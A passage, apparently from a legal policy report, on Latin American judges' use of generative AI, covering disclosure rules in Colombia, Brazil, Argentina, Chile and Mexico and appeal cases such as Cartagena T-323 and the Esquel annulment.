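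With a clerk's help, the judge has just enough time to review every ruling. The clerk spends 35 hours a week checking every citation and fact. The judge spends 34 minutes per ruling reading the draft and rechecking three citations and five facts chosen at random. If the clerk has missed one false citation among the ten in a draft, the judge has a 30% chance of finding it. This schedule leaves the judge no time to weigh the evidence or decide the cases, so it assumes that the judge did both at another time, perhaps during the hearing.

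Many Brazilian judgments are repetitive, and a court that decides two hundred identical pension claims can check the shared citations once. The average week is therefore less demanding than the calculation suggests, except when the cases are contested. Software could also shorten the work. If the tool displayed the source passage next to each statement, and checking a citation then took one minute and a fact half a minute, a full check would take about 33 minutes, and the judge could do the week's checks alone in 19 hours. But the tool would also select which passages to display, so the reviewer would still have to search the filings for omitted arguments.

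### The comparison with clerks' drafts

Defenders of AI drafting often argue that judges have always signed clerks' drafts with little reading, so it is unfair to hold a machine to a standard the old system never met. Their claim about judges is plausible for high-volume offices such as the Mexican Supreme Court's former central drafting unit.

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands comparing how closely people followed the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. The experiments had 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, with civil servants in the last. Participants did not defer more to the algorithm. If this holds for judges, a judge who trusts an AI draft too much would probably trust a clerk's draft too much as well.

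The reply leaves out the reading that clerks do in order to write. In the calculation above, a clerk who drafts by hand would do much of the 60 minutes of checking while writing, but a clerk who pastes documents into a tool could skip it, leaving the judge's quick look as the only check.

Judges learn which clerks are careless with dates and read their drafts more closely. They have more trouble learning a model's weaknesses, because its mistakes do not follow a person's habits and the supplier can change the version without the judge noticing. When many courts use the same tool, a weakness in how it summarises one kind of claim can recur in all of them, whereas a careless clerk affects one office.

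A current model may well summarise a 400-page file more accurately than a tired clerk, and a court that has both can use the model to check the clerk. The strongest case for using AI in drafting is therefore that it could free clerks to check drafts. A court loses that benefit if it uses the time saved to employ fewer clerks or to demand more rulings from each of them.

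## Telling the parties that AI was used

A judgment may read the same whether the judge checked every cited ruling and date in an AI draft or signed it unread. Disclosure means telling the parties, in the decision or the case file, that someone used AI and for what. It can't prove that anyone checked the draft, but it gives the parties a starting point for checking it themselves. The region's rules differ on when judges must disclose AI use and in how much detail, and they attach almost no consequences to failing to disclose it.

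### Colombia's detailed statement

Colombia has the most demanding rule in force. In Ruling T-323 of 2024, the Constitutional Court made transparency one of its criteria for judicial use of AI and called for national guidelines. The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura, which administers the country's courts, issued them that December in *Acuerdo PCSJA24-12243* (2024). They bind judges and court staff, but are only guidance for others in the justice system, presumably including prosecutors.

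Under article 10, staff must expressly report any use of generative AI that supports their work. If the use is reflected in a substantive decision, they must also give the name of the tool, its model and provider, the date, the purpose, how they used it and the prompts. They must declare that they read, understood and accepted the terms of use. They must also mark any text taken directly from the tool with quotation marks, bold, italics or some other device. All this can go in the body of the decision, a footnote, an annex or elsewhere in the case file.

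The guidelines give two reasons for disclosing AI use. One is that interested people should know about it and have an effective chance to contest it. The other is closer to the rule against plagiarism, since article 8 forbids staff to pass off AI text as their own.

Because the duty to disclose applies so broadly, a judge can't easily argue that a use was too minor to mention. Article 4 requires special transparency for some uses, including arithmetic, summaries of facts and testimony, and help with tasks that affect the reasoning. The Lima judge who cited ChatGPT in a footnote in 2023 would have failed this standard because he gave neither the prompt nor the answer. Read literally, the duty also covers a clerk who asks a chatbot to correct the commas in an email. Staff who get used to ignoring the duty for such minor tasks may also ignore it when drafting judgments.

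Marking AI passages works for pasted text, although judgments already use quotation marks and italics for statutes and witnesses. It works less well when a judge has cut, reordered and half rewritten the text, as careful reviewers do. Article 10 has no instruction for paragraphs that mix the judge's writing with the AI's, so the most carelessly copied text is the easiest to label.

The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura set no consequence for leaving the statement out. Article 8 tells judges not to use AI to weigh evidence or solve legal problems, so a judge who did so and then complied with article 10 would be reporting their own breach. This gives judges a reason to omit the statement in the cases where an appellant would most want it.

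### Brazil's discretionary mention

In Brazil, by contrast, article 19, paragraph 6, of the final text of Resolution 615 lets judges who use generative AI to help write a judicial act choose whether to mention it in the decision. The court's internal system must record the use automatically either way, so the court has information that the litigant may never receive.

Article 1 of the text that CNJ approved in February 2025 also helps to explain the choice. It provides that litigants should be aware of AI use "when applicable", as long as this does not harm the efficiency or credibility of proceedings and decisions. CNJ seems to have worried that people would trust a ruling less if they knew about the tool. That worry has some basis, but it gives judges the most reason not to tell the litigants who are most likely to object.

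The CNJ requires electronic case systems that use AI to list the models and their versions on the main screen. It must also publish a plain-language catalogue of the courts' AI applications with the risk level of each. A lawyer can learn from these that a court has a drafting tool, but not whether it was used in a particular client's ruling. A ruling that doesn't mention AI may still have been drafted with it, because judges are free to leave that out.

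### Argentina's provinces before and after Esquel

Argentina's provinces run their own courts and write their own AI rules. In April 2025, Chubut, where Esquel is, adopted the Poder Judicial de Chubut's *Directivas para el uso ético y responsable de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2025). They require trained staff to review every AI output before it enters a case, but do not expressly require staff to tell the parties. The same month, the Poder Judicial de Jujuy's *Protocolo para el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2025) introduced an authorisation form for using AI, which could inform the court's administration without informing anyone in the case. The Poder Judicial del Neuquén's *Recommendations for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence GenAI*, which are mandatory for all its staff, call for transparency and human supervision.

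*Copiar y pegar* (Giammalva Bonfigli, 2026) describes a 2025 resolution that lets staff of the City of Buenos Aires judiciary choose their AI tools if they document every use, verify the results and take responsibility for the final text. This documentation helps supervisors, but the parties benefit only if someone adds it to the case file.

The Esquel case tested a gap in Chubut's directives, which do not expressly require disclosure of AI use. A robbery conviction still contained the chatbot's line introducing a section "ready to copy and paste". In October 2025 the criminal chamber annulled the conviction, objecting both to the leftover line and to the judge's failure to record that he had used AI or what he had asked it for. Without that record nobody could trace his reasoning, so the chamber treated the decision as equivalent to one without reasons. In effect, it read a disclosure duty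 into the directives.

The province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut (2026), rejected that reading five months later, in March 2026, and reversed the annulment. It held that a judge must give reasons that others can check but need not document the tools used to reach them. The directives still bind staff, and a judge in Chubut can apparently follow them without telling the parties that AI was used.

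Other jurisdictions kept writing rules after the annulment. An updated good-practice manual for the courts of the City of Buenos Aires was approved in December 2025 (Comité de Estandarización en Inteligencia Artificial, *Acta de la reunion del 10 de diciembre de 2025*, 2025). The province of San Luis followed in April 2026 with *Uso responsable de IA en el PJSL* (Poder Judicial de San Luis, 2026).

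The most ambitious proposal comes from Buenos Aires province. Article 29 of the draft that SCBA put out for consultation in June 2026 borrows most of Colombia's article 10, including disclosure of the tool, model, date, purpose and marked passages. It omits the prompts and the declaration about terms of use, and adds that disclosure guarantees the parties' due process and their ability to challenge the decision. The court extended the consultation from July to 21 August, according to the court workers' union, the Asociación Judicial Bonaerense (2026). The draft is only guidance until the court approves a final version.

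One clause of the draft comes close to attaching a consequence to not disclosing AI use. Under it, nobody may be detained, or have their fundamental rights affected, on the basis of decisions adopted through AI if they were not told about it, cannot understand the criteria or have no effective way to appeal. But a judge could reply that a person adopted the decision and the tool only wrote it up, so the clause may offer little protection to someone whose conviction rests on AI-written grounds.

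### Chile and Mexico

Chile's August 2026 circular was about which platform to use, and the summaries of the October policy focus on prohibited uses. Without the policy's text, a litigant in Santiago cannot tell whether a judge has to disclose using Copilot Chat. Lillo's account of undeclared editing suggests that many would not do so unprompted.

One of Mexico's two non-binding federal precedents on chatbots calls for transparency. The State of Mexico's November rules, as the press describes them, apparently don't require judges to tell the parties that they used AI, and the federal Supreme Court has no published guidelines. In the federal courts, disclosure has depended on the person, as Rodríguez Mondragón's openness and Guerrero's silence showed.

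| Jurisdiction | What triggers the duty | What the judge must state | Where | Consequence of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | Any generative AI use, with a full statement if a substantive decision reflects it | Tool, model, provider, date, terms accepted, purpose, method, prompts, passages | Body, footnote, annex or case file | None in the guidelines |
| Brazil | No duty to the parties | Nothing, though the judge may mention the use | Body of the decision | None, because silence is allowed |
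| Buenos Aires province (draft) | Much as in Colombia | Colombia's list without the prompts or the terms | Case file, body or footnote | None for AI-written grounds, unless the clause on detention and fundamental rights applies |
| Chubut | No express duty | Nothing | Not specified | None by itself, according to the province's highest court |

### What a useful statement contains

Suppose that a court rejects a civil appeal after using AI for part of the ruling. A useful statement, with invented details, might read:

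> On 3 November 2026 the drafting clerk used Copilot Chat, through the court's institutional account, to summarise the notice of appeal (pages 112 to 131 of the file) and to turn the judge's notes on the time limit into paragraphs 7 to 9. The summary became paragraph 4. The judge had decided the appeal before the clerk opened the tool, and the tool did not receive the witness recordings. The clerk compared paragraph 4 with the notice and restored a ground of appeal that the tool had left out. The judge read both rulings cited in paragraph 8. Annex 2 contains the prompts.

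The appellant's lawyer now knows to compare paragraph 4 with the notice of appeal and to look up two rulings. If the lawyer's complaint is about how the judge weighed the witnesses in paragraph 11, the statement indicates that the tool had no part in that weighing.

A notice such as "The court used artificial intelligence in preparing this ruling" gives the appellant reason to doubt every line of the ruling but no way to resolve that doubt. The tool may have corrected the spelling or written the whole assessment of the evidence. The appellant does not learn which paragraphs to check, whether the tool had the complete file or whether anybody read the citations.

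The sample describes the checks that the clerk and the judge made. Colombian staff have a separate duty to verify AI output, but article 10 does not require them to describe how they did so. Buenos Aires province already requires control over AI results to be "documented", but the draft's statement to the parties does not have to include that documentation. One sentence about these checks would probably help an appellant more than the judge's declaration about terms of use, which mainly protects the institution.

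The prompts are also worth disclosing. The most revealing words in the Santiago ruling of October 2026 were "rejecting/upholding", two alternatives that nobody had chosen between. A statement under the Buenos Aires draft could name the tool, the task and the paragraphs without mentioning that unresolved choice. Because prompts can contain confidential facts, a court might put them in the case file but leave them out of the published version.

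A disclosure statement cannot prove that the judge decided the case before using AI. The judge in T-323 had reproduced his questions to ChatGPT and its answers in his ruling, and he told the Constitutional Court that he had decided the case before asking them. Giammalva Bonfigli points out that his openness was a sign of good faith but could not establish the order of events. The sample statement has the same weakness where it states that the judge decided first. A short dated note of the outcome, saved in the file before anyone opened the tool, would be better evidence.

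### The case for telling the parties

The strongest reason to tell the parties is that it helps their lawyers decide what to check first. At the speeds assumed earlier for a judge, a lawyer would need an hour to check every citation and fact in an eight-page ruling. If the court discloses that it used AI only in paragraphs containing a total of two citations and four facts, the lawyer can check those in 14 minutes. A careful lawyer would still check the rest, since people misquote rulings too, but the order matters when there are only a few days to appeal. Disclosure helps people without a lawyer much less.

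Supporters also expect disclosure to build trust, but the evidence for that is poor. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann report thirteen experiments in which people trusted those who disclosed using AI less than those who did not, whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The experiments did not cover judges, for whom the effect may well be weaker or stronger. They also found that trust fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when people admitted it themselves. The public learned about the Santiago, Puente Alto and Esquel cases through exposure. Disclosure could therefore reduce trust in courts somewhat in ordinary cases but prevent a larger loss in cases where the AI use would otherwise be exposed.

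A disclosure is more likely to deter careless use of AI if it is specific. A judge can sign "AI was used" without reading anything, but signing "the judge read both rulings cited in paragraph 8" means either reading them or putting a false statement in a judgment. But disclosure can make people feel that they have already done their duty. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore paid advisers more when the people they advised overestimated the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive gave more inflated advice than those who did not. A judge who has disclosed the use of AI might check less and leave the parties to find the errors.

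### The objections

Some officials will hide AI use because they find it embarrassing. Diario Judicial (2026), an Argentine legal newspaper, surveyed its readers and found that many lawyers had more difficulty admitting that they use AI than learning to use it. They feared that others would see it as cheating, a lack of ability or a loss of authorship. The respondents were self-selected lawyers, but Maranhão's Brazilian survey found similar silence inside the courts. A universal duty to disclose would at least spread the embarrassment evenly, whereas under Brazil's rule it falls only on judges who volunteer the information.

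Staff may also fear being blamed. The Asociación Judicial Bonaerense objects that the provincial draft makes workers answer for the reliability of tools they do not control. If a ruling discloses that a clerk used a tool, the clerk could become the obvious person to blame, as the substitute *relator* did in Santiago, even though three other people had signed.

A duty to disclose may produce boilerplate. If every ruling ends with the same sentence about AI and human supervision, lawyers will stop reading it. Requiring each statement to list paragraph numbers and checks makes copying harder but takes time. At three minutes per statement, 35 judgments a week would need an hour and three quarters, almost 9% of the 20 hours a judge has for checking them under the earlier calculation. Court software could fill in the tool, the date and the prompts, and the clerk would add the rest. Spelling corrections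 could be exempt, which would limit statements to cases with something to report.

Disclosure is less likely to prompt needless appeals than it may seem. Diario Judicial (2026) reported in August that a criminal appeals chamber in Morón, near Buenos Aires, found that a lawyer had used AI to write an appeal and had left fragments of the exchange in it. The chamber held that using AI does not by itself void a filing and that the consequences depend on the actual arguments and on whether there was harm. If courts apply the same test to judgments, as Chubut's highest court did, an appellant gains nothing by merely pointing to a disclosure. Some will still try, at least at first, and a vague notice encourages them more than a detailed one because it lets them imagine that the tool wrote everything.

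The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut raised a deeper objection, that deliberation is secret. It treated AI tools like the books, precedents and academic exchanges that a judge may consult, and held that judges do not have to account for the materials they adopted or rejected. In its view, having to do so would reduce their independence and freedom to decide.

The court's argument is persuasive for a judge who tries out an argument on a chatbot and discards it, since publishing every such exchange would expose half-formed doubts and give parties material for challenges. It is less persuasive for text that ends up in the ruling. Judges who quote a treatise normally name it, and nobody thinks this exposes their deliberations. Disclosing that a tool summarised the appeal doesn't reveal how any judge voted either. The argument therefore supports limiting disclosure to tasks and passages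 that reached the final text, and making prompts available only when someone has a reason to ask for them.

Judges have never told the parties which paragraphs a clerk drafted, so it can seem arbitrary to label the ones AI drafted. Giammalva Bonfigli concedes that no single difference between a clerk and a chatbot is decisive, but argues that together the rules clerks work under make it possible to verify that the judge controlled the work. Private use of a chatbot has no comparable framework. He proposes building one from a log of queries, a duty to verify, a signed declaration that the judge adopts the reasoning, notice to the parties and protection of personal data.

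His argument supports internal controls more directly than it supports notice, because the framework for clerks, to the extent that it works, does so without notice to the parties. If a court recorded and supervised its AI tools as closely as he proposes, the case for a notice in every ruling would be weaker. The case for notice is strongest where a judge or clerk uses a private account, because the court then has no framework of its own and the parties are the only people left who might check.

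### Whether judges comply

Nobody appears to have published a count of decisions that carry an AI statement in any of the five countries. The available information is about AI use. The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura reports that about 30% of the Colombian judicial staff who answered its survey in July 2024 had used AI at work, mostly generative tools in free or commercial versions. Almost 92% thought the judiciary needed guidelines. Gutiérrez and Peralta also surveyed judicial staff that year, including 1,391 people starting a course on AI. All of this predates the duty to disclose, so it can serve as a baseline for use but does not show whether staff comply.

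If the 30% who use AI handled 30% of Colombia's 600,000 or more tutelas a year, and used it in only one ruling out of ten, about 18,000 tutela rulings a year should include a statement that AI was used. This estimate is rough, because both assumptions are guesses and the survey included staff who never draft rulings. But if a search found only a few dozen statements, it would be hard to explain the difference by bad guesses alone.

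Such a search would be fairly easy, because a judge who follows article 10 has to name the tool. Miranda Lozano's method of searching public databases for typical phrases would work with "ChatGPT", "Copilot" or the number of the Acuerdo. It is harder to find out how many rulings should have included a statement. Colombian staff have to report AI projects to the Consejo, but article 14 excludes occasional individual use, which is probably how most AI text reaches a judgment. In Brazil, a court could compare its automatic records of AI use with the decisions that mention AI to learn how often judges choose to disclose it.

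The leftover replies in the nine Chilean decisions and in Esquel suggest little voluntary openness, since they were there by accident.

When rules require a statement only if AI was used, readers cannot tell whether a ruling without one was written without AI or the judge failed to disclose it. A court could instead require every ruling to state whether generative AI was used. Spelling checkers with AI functions would cause some confusion, and the statement could still be false. But the statements would be easy to count, and a judge who wanted to hide the use of AI would have to sign a false statement instead of leaving it out. In the Sincelejo case, nobody has established how a nonexistent quotation got into the order, but under such a rule the creditor would at least have had the tribunal's written answer on whether it used AI.

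## Challenging an AI-assisted decision on appeal

The creditor in the Sincelejo case won without learning whether the tribunal had used AI, because the Supreme Court only had to compare the tribunal's quotations with the real rulings. Most people who suspect that AI wrote their judgment lack evidence that is so easy to check. None of the five countries appears to have a statute that makes AI use alone a ground for annulment, so a party has to rely on an existing ground, such as missing reasons, a biased judge or a violation of due process. Courts disagree about what these grounds require when AI drafted part of the text.

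### The Cartagena judge and ChatGPT

In Colombia's leading case, the mother of a boy with autism asked his health insurer to waive its fees for his care and to pay for transport to his therapy. A municipal judge in Cartagena granted her tutela in December 2022. On 30 January 2023, a circuit judge upheld that ruling and included ChatGPT's answers in his reasons. He had asked the chatbot, among other things, whether judges should grant tutelas in such cases. The mother had won, and the Constitutional Court itself raised the issue of his use of ChatGPT when it reviewed the case.

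The Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* starts from doubts about whether a judge or an AI had issued a ruling, and whether the ruling's reasons came from hallucinations and bias. The Court took sworn testimony from the judge and tested ChatGPT, whose answers changed depending on whether the user claimed to be a judge, claimed to be a student, or did not say who they were.

The Court found no violation of due process, mainly because of the order of the judge's ruling. He had stated his conclusion, set out the constitutional rules and a precedent with matching facts, and applied them to the boy's case before announcing that he would consult ChatGPT. The Court concluded that the chatbot had added to his reasoning without replacing it, and that it had not weighed any evidence.

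The order of the paragraphs is no better proof of timing than the judge's word, but the paragraphs before the ChatGPT passage were enough to decide the case, so the judgment would still be reasoned without that passage.

The Court criticised him on most other points. ChatGPT had wrongly named Law 1753 of 2015, a national development plan, as the source of the exemption from fees, and he copied the answer into a ruling in which he said he had checked the information. The Court held that it is inadmissible to ask a general chatbot how to resolve a case. It also thought that reproducing the questions and answers was only partial transparency, since the answers depend on the context the user supplies. The only duty he had fully met was privacy, because he had not entered any personal data. The Court called his use of the tool improper but his ruling completely valid.

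The judgment sets twelve criteria for future use of AI: transparency, responsibility, privacy, no substitution of human reasoning, verification, risk prevention, equality, human control, ethical self-regulation, good practice, continuous monitoring and suitability. The judgment's account of when judges breach their duties is more useful to an appellant. Judges do so if they use AI for reasoning that they may not delegate, hide its use and so weaken a party's ability to contest the ruling, fail to verify the information, or expose private data. They may not delegate interpreting facts, weighing evidence, giving reasons or deciding. AI may help with administration and with correcting or summarising texts.

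The Court did not say that every breach voids a ruling, and the Cartagena judgment stood despite two. It tied invalidity most clearly to replacement of the judge, because a party has a right to the "natural judge", the judge appointed by law beforehand. The Court also listed the ways to raise the issue: a request for annulment before the same judge, the stage of proceedings for curing defects, an ordinary appeal, or a tutela against the ruling. Losano (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, asks whether the signing judge or the program's creator is responsible for errors in such a ruling. On appeal the question hardly arises, since the higher court reviews a text that only the judge has signed.

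Two Colombian civil-society groups wanted the Court to be more cautious. Karisma y El Veinte (2024) argued that the case, the legal framework and the country's earlier experience were far too limited a basis for assessing generative AI in the courts in general, and were concerned that nobody had assessed its impact on human rights. The Court adopted their sentence on digitalisation and rights almost word for word in its instructions to the judiciary's administrators, but those instructions do not expressly require an impact assessment.

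### The Esquel annulment

Unlike the Cartagena judge, the judge in the Esquel robbery case did not disclose that he had used AI. On 4 June 2025 he sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for taking 2,000 pesos and 400 dollars from a flat. The prosecution relied heavily on footage from neighbours' security cameras, which a police officer had reported on and an expert had compared with photographs of the defendant and his car.

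The defence asked the judge to reject this evidence because it had seen no formal record of how the police copied the videos, and because the expert's report was dated five days after the examination was due to take place. Section IV of the judgment dismissed both objections. The line "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste" appeared directly above that section.

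The defence did not mention AI in the grounds of its appeal. The three appeal judges came across the line when they turned to Section IV to see how the trial judge had answered the objections. Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025) contains a separate opinion from each of them:

- Carina Estefanía thought it probable that the trial judge had delegated the decision. She added that nobody would have discovered the use of AI if he had deleted the line.
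- Martín Zacchino accepted that Chubut's rules allow judges to use AI. He could not tell whether this judge had asked the tool to tidy his own text or to devise the legal answer. The instruction to leave out citations made matters worse, because it removed the sources that a reader could have checked.
- Hernán Dal Verme equated reasons of unknown origin with dogmatic assertions, which the province's code of criminal procedure does not accept as reasons. He searched the judge's earlier oral verdict for an explanation that might repair the defect and found only a bare mention of the objections.

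The chamber annulled the conviction on its own initiative and ordered a new trial before another judge. Dal Verme explained that if the chamber had answered the objections itself, its answer would have been the first valid one, and the defendant would have lost his right to have a higher court review it. To protect him, the chamber also ruled that he could not receive a higher sentence and that the prosecution could not show the videos it had failed to play at the first trial.

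In Section IV, the trial judge described the video evidence as "presented and reproduced", although nobody had played it in court. Zacchino noted the discrepancy in a footnote but did not pursue it. A court can establish this error from the trial record without knowing whether the judge or the tool introduced it. An annulment based on the error and its importance to the conviction would have been harder to overturn than one based on unknown authorship.

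### Chubut's highest court reverses

The prosecution challenged the annulment, and the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut revoked it on 13 March 2026. Under the province's code, a court may annul a decision only if an irregularity substantially affects a constitutional guarantee or causes a party concrete harm. The court held that uncertainty about how a judge wrote a ruling meets neither condition, and that a breach of the province's AI directives is not a new ground for annulment. In its view, the chamber had reviewed how the judgment was written when it should have reviewed the content.

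The court sent the case back to the Esquel chamber, where different judges would decide the defence's original objections. This benefited the defendant, because a full review of the camera evidence could still lead to an acquittal. But 282 days after his conviction, no higher court had ruled on those objections.

The ruling is persuasive in arguing that nobody can reconstruct how a judge worked with a clerk either, and that courts do not annul judgments for that reason. It is less persuasive in saying that the chamber should have accepted that the will and the reasons in the judgment belonged to the trial judge, because that was the point in dispute. The court insisted that human control must be real and critical and must come before the ruling, but if a signature settles who did the reasoning, a party cannot show that the control was missing.

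### A Mexican court approves its own calculation

The Mexican decision arose from an *amparo*, a constitutional suit against an act of authority. A judge can suspend the act while the suit continues, but if the suspension might harm someone else, the claimant has to provide a guarantee to cover the damage. In 2025, a federal appeals court for civil cases in the State of Mexico used three chatbots to calculate such a guarantee.

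According to Cuarto Poder, the court defended the practice in two non-binding theses, short statements of legal criteria that Mexican courts publish for use in later cases. In one, the court declared AI a valid tool for calculating guarantees because it could reduce human error in complex sums, make the method visible, treat similar cases consistently and save time. In the other, it set minimum conditions for any judicial use of AI: proportionality and avoidance of harm, protection of personal data, transparency, and human supervision and decision-making.

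The arithmetic in such a calculation is simple. Suppose the suspension delays payment of 1,000,000 pesos, and the court uses an annual rate of 8% and expects the suit to last six months. The guarantee for lost interest is then 40,000 pesos, or 80,000 if the suit is likely to last a year. A spreadsheet does this sum without error and gives the same result every time. Choosing the rate and estimating the length of the suit are harder. These are legal judgements that the parties may want to dispute, so a chatbot that suggests either figure is doing more than arithmetic.

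The court also assessed its own conduct. Rulings of this kind are normally final, so no higher court reviewed whether the chatbots' assumptions were sound. The second thesis resembles the Colombian criteria, but it does not settle what happens to a ruling when the judge ignores the conditions. A litigant could cite it to show that a judge had acted badly, but would still need another legal ground to have the ruling set aside.

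### Rulings set aside without proof that AI wrote them

The Sincelejo order is Colombia's closest example of an annulment for nonexistent citations. The Corte Suprema de Justicia drew on T-323, which distinguishes four kinds of defective reasoning: absent, contradictory, incomplete, and false, meaning that it openly departs from the proven truth.

The Supreme Court set the order aside because the tribunal had relied only on the false quotations, but it did not declare that the creditor should win. The tribunal could, in principle, reach the same result with real authorities. The Supreme Court ruled 72 days after the faulty order.

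The premature conviction in Cali raised a different issue, the judge's impartiality. El Cronista reports that the Supreme Court set aside the orders refusing to remove the judge and stated that AI may not replace a judge's own assessment of the evidence or draft decisions that imply conclusions about guilt. Taken literally, the drafting ban would cover any criminal verdict, even one the judge had already reached and explained in notes. The court could have reached the same result without so strict a rule, because a finished conviction in the file before closing arguments would raise the same doubt about impartiality if a clerk had written it.

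### Four tests for validity

The rulings yield four tests, and a judgment can pass one and fail another.

| Test | Main source | What the higher court examines | When the ruling falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Corte Constitucional, T-323 | Whether the judge did the reasoning and made the decision | The tool did work that a judge may not delegate |
| Traceability | Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, since reversed | Whether anyone can separate the judge's reasoning from the tool's | Nobody can do so on a point central to the case |
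| Dependence | Corte Suprema de Justicia, Sincelejo case | Whether the conclusion rests on false material | The false material was the only essential support |
| Stated reasons | Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut | Whether the written reasons are rational, sufficient and consistent | The reasons fail in a way that causes harm or affects a guarantee |

The replacement test most closely matches what people fear about AI in court, but applying it requires knowing what happened in the judge's office. The traceability test avoids this problem by treating the lack of knowledge as the defect. It gives judges a strong reason to keep records, but a court can also use it to void a sound judgment in which the tool only corrected the grammar.

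The tests of dependence and stated reasons are based on the text, so a party can apply them with the judgment, the case file and a law library. But a fluent justification can pass them even if the judge never considered it.

### One invented ruling under each test

Suppose a landlord keeps a tenant's deposit of 800 dollars, claiming that the tenant damaged the flat. The judge reads the file and tells the clerk to order the money returned. The clerk asks a chatbot to write the reasons and does not mention it. The judge skims the draft and signs.

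The judgment gives two grounds. The first is that the contract obliges the landlord to document any damage, and the landlord submitted no documents. The second is a precedent holding that landlords must prove damage. The contract clause is real and the result is correct, but the precedent does not exist. The landlord's lawyer searches for it, finds nothing and appeals.

The judgment is at serious risk under the replacement test. The judge chose the outcome, but the tool supplied the grounds, and giving reasons is one of the tasks that T-323 reserves for people. This judge can't point to self-written paragraphs that decided the case, as the Cartagena judge could, although the one-sentence instruction to the clerk may persuade a lenient court that a person did the essential reasoning. The landlord also has to prove what happened, and the only evidence so far is a missing precedent.

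Under the traceability test, the higher court would void the judgment if it knew that a tool had written the reasons, since nobody could separate the judge's contribution from the chatbot's. But the clerk left no trace of the tool, so the court never applies the test. If the clerk had forgotten to delete the chatbot's opening line, the court would void the same judgment, so the test is hardest on people who conceal their use of AI badly.

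The judgment passes the dependence test because the contract clause supports the result without the precedent. It probably passes the stated-reasons test too. An appeals court would delete the citation to the invented case, note that the contract clause is sufficient and confirm the order. The tenant would keep the money, and the landlord would receive a corrected explanation.

The last two results would be reversed if the contract had no such clause and the precedent were the only ground. The judgment would then fail the dependence test, even if a statute the judge never mentioned led to the same outcome. Depending on its powers, the higher court could apply the statute itself or send the case back, but it could not treat the original reasons as adequate.

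The case is harder under every test if all the citations are real but the chatbot's draft leaves out a message in which the tenant admitted breaking a door. Nothing in the judgment would look wrong, and the appeals court would find the omission only if someone compared the judgment's reasons with the landlord's own filings. An appellant therefore has good reason to list the arguments that the judgment did not answer.

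Under article 489 of Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure, a decision does not count as reasoned if its grounds would fit any other decision, if it ignores arguments that could change the result, or if it invokes a precedent without identifying its decisive grounds and showing that the case fits them. The legislature wrote this rule in 2015 with human boilerplate in mind, but the faults it lists are also typical of AI drafts. A party can rely on it without proving that anyone used AI.

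Litigants face similar tests for their own AI-drafted filings, as shown by a Morón criminal chamber ruling reported in Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026). According to Dal Verme's opinion in the Esquel case, a civil chamber in Morón had earlier treated an appeal as abandoned because AI-invented precedents undermined its reasoning. The two rulings are compatible because both chambers looked at what was left of the argument.

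It would make sense for a higher court to begin with the stated reasons and their sources, because checking them requires no evidence about the AI tool. If they are defective, the court has a ground for setting the ruling aside without investigating further. If they are sound, the court should still ask about AI use when there is an objective sign that nobody read a passage and that passage decides a disputed point. A stray chatbot line meets both conditions if it appears above the grounds for admitting the main evidence, but not if it appears above the list of the parties' names.

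### Who has to prove that a judge used AI

A party who alleges an irregularity normally has to prove it, and courts presume that the judge who signed a judgment decided the case. This is sensible for most complaints, but when the complaint is about AI use, the evidence is in the judge's browser history or a company's records, and the appellant has only a few days to act.

Leftover chatbot text is the strongest evidence of AI use that an outsider can find. Even so, the Esquel chamber had to rule out that a subordinate had written the line. Zacchino considered this possibility, but the judge had no such staff, and the neutral Spanish was typical of a chatbot. The line showed that the judge had used a tool but not what he had asked it for, and the chamber and the province's highest court disagreed over that gap.

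A nonexistent precedent is weaker evidence that a ruling was drafted with AI. Suppose that clerks use AI to draft 200 of 1,000 rulings, and that 3% of those cite a nonexistent precedent, as do 0.5% of the other 800 because people also copy references wrongly. Six AI-drafted rulings and four others would then contain the error, so a ruling that contains it would have a 60% chance of being AI-drafted. That justifies asking the judge about AI use but is poor proof of it, and a score from an AI detector adds little.

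The appellant can also ask the court that issued the ruling whether it used AI. A request for annulment before the same judge is simple, but that judge has to rule on their own conduct. Colombia's tutela is better suited to the purpose because the court becomes the respondent. Under Decree 2591 of 1991, the judge hearing the tutela can demand a report from the court and, if it doesn't arrive in time, may treat the claimant's facts as true. A party could therefore state that a passage came from an undeclared AI tool and ask the higher judge to question the court about it.

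The Sincelejo creditor did not need to raise this point. A claimant who does raise it should ask something narrow, because a general question about AI is likely to get a general answer about human supervision. For example, the claimant could ask whether anyone used generative AI to write paragraphs 7 to 9, who compared the quotations with the rulings, and when.

In Chile, a party who seeks annulment of a criminal judgment can present evidence of the circumstances on which the challenge is based, but must offer it in the application, which is due within ten days of notification. A defence lawyer who first suspects AI on the ninth day has little time to find a witness or obtain a document, so it helps to search the judgment for chatbot phrases and check its citations immediately.

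The Constitutional Court had more power to investigate than any litigant. It chose the case, questioned the judge under oath and ran its own tests on ChatGPT. Ordinary appeals courts rarely do anything similar, so a rule that depends on such an inquiry will protect few people.

A fairer rule would divide the burden between the appellant and the judge who signed the decision. The appellant would first have to point to an objective sign of AI use, such as leftover chatbot text, an invented precedent or a quotation that the source does not contain. The judge would then have to state whether a tool produced the passage, what input it received and who checked the result. If the judge did not answer, the higher court would disregard the passage and decide whether the rest of the judgment was sufficient. The idea is familiar in Colombia, where the General Procedural Code lets judges shift the burden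 of proof to whichever party is better placed to prove a fact, although the judge is not a party to an ordinary appeal.

The question concerns only published text, so it should not expose a judge's deliberations. If the judge does not answer, the consequence is also mild, because a sound judgment would survive the loss of one passage. Appellants could still use the procedure to harass judges, so it should require a visible sign of AI use, not just a lawyer's feeling that a paragraph sounds artificial.

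### What annulment costs

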